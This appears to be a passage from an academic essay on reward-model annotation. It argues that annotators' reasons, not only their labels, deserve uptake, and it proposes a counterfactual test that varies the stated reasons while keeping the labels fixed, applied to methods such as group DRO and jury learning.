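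*Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (Freedman, 2009) gives this reply some support. Longino presents diversity among scientists as a way to get more objective knowledge. Freedman argues that Longino's account gives a good reason to want diversity, but a political one. If the case for including minority annotators is also political, a political remedy such as extra votes may be enough.

This reply seems right for matters of taste. People who like short answers should get a reasonable share of them, or a setting that lets them choose, and nobody needs to examine their motives. The reply is much weaker when annotators supply evidence. Someone who has noticed a dangerous dosage is owed a correction, and so are the users who would have followed the advice. Even for taste, someone must decide what share is fair, and annotators may reasonably object to the groups or the weights. A developer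 who relies on fair influence therefore needs a way to hear objections to the rules, even if individual labels need no response.

### Changing the reasons and keeping the labels

A developer can test for uptake by changing the reasons for a set of labels while keeping the labels fixed. For example, the developer could choose contested pairs in which the rejected answer is longer and contains a table, then prepare two files with identical labels. In one, the annotators say that their screen readers can't handle the tables, and in the other, that the answers are too long. The developer would then put each file through the whole process, including any human review, and compare the trained models, the guidelines and the replies to annotators. New prompts that offer a long answer without a table and a short answer with one will show whether the models have learned different things.

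Training runs and reviewers both vary by chance, so the developer should repeat each version several times, using separate teams that each see only one file. The two versions have to differ more from each other than repeats of the same version do. The replies matter because a reviewer may reject both complaints for different reasons, leaving the model and the guidelines unchanged.

Importance weighting, group DRO and jury learning fail the test when the developer receives only the labels, because the two training files are then identical. Rationale-aware aggregation fails if it uses explanations only to detect carelessness, but can pass if different complaints lead to different treatment. An organization that reviews high-loss groups passes if its reviewers read the reasons and act on them.

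Passing is not enough to establish uptake, since a process might react to irrelevant features of the text. Two further versions help check this. Rewording a reason without changing its meaning should make no difference. If a true claim is replaced with a false one, such as a complaint about an error the answer does not contain, the reviewers should reject the false claim and explain why.

Developers who do not want to invent complaints can look for real annotators who chose the same response for different reasons, and ask what reply each received.
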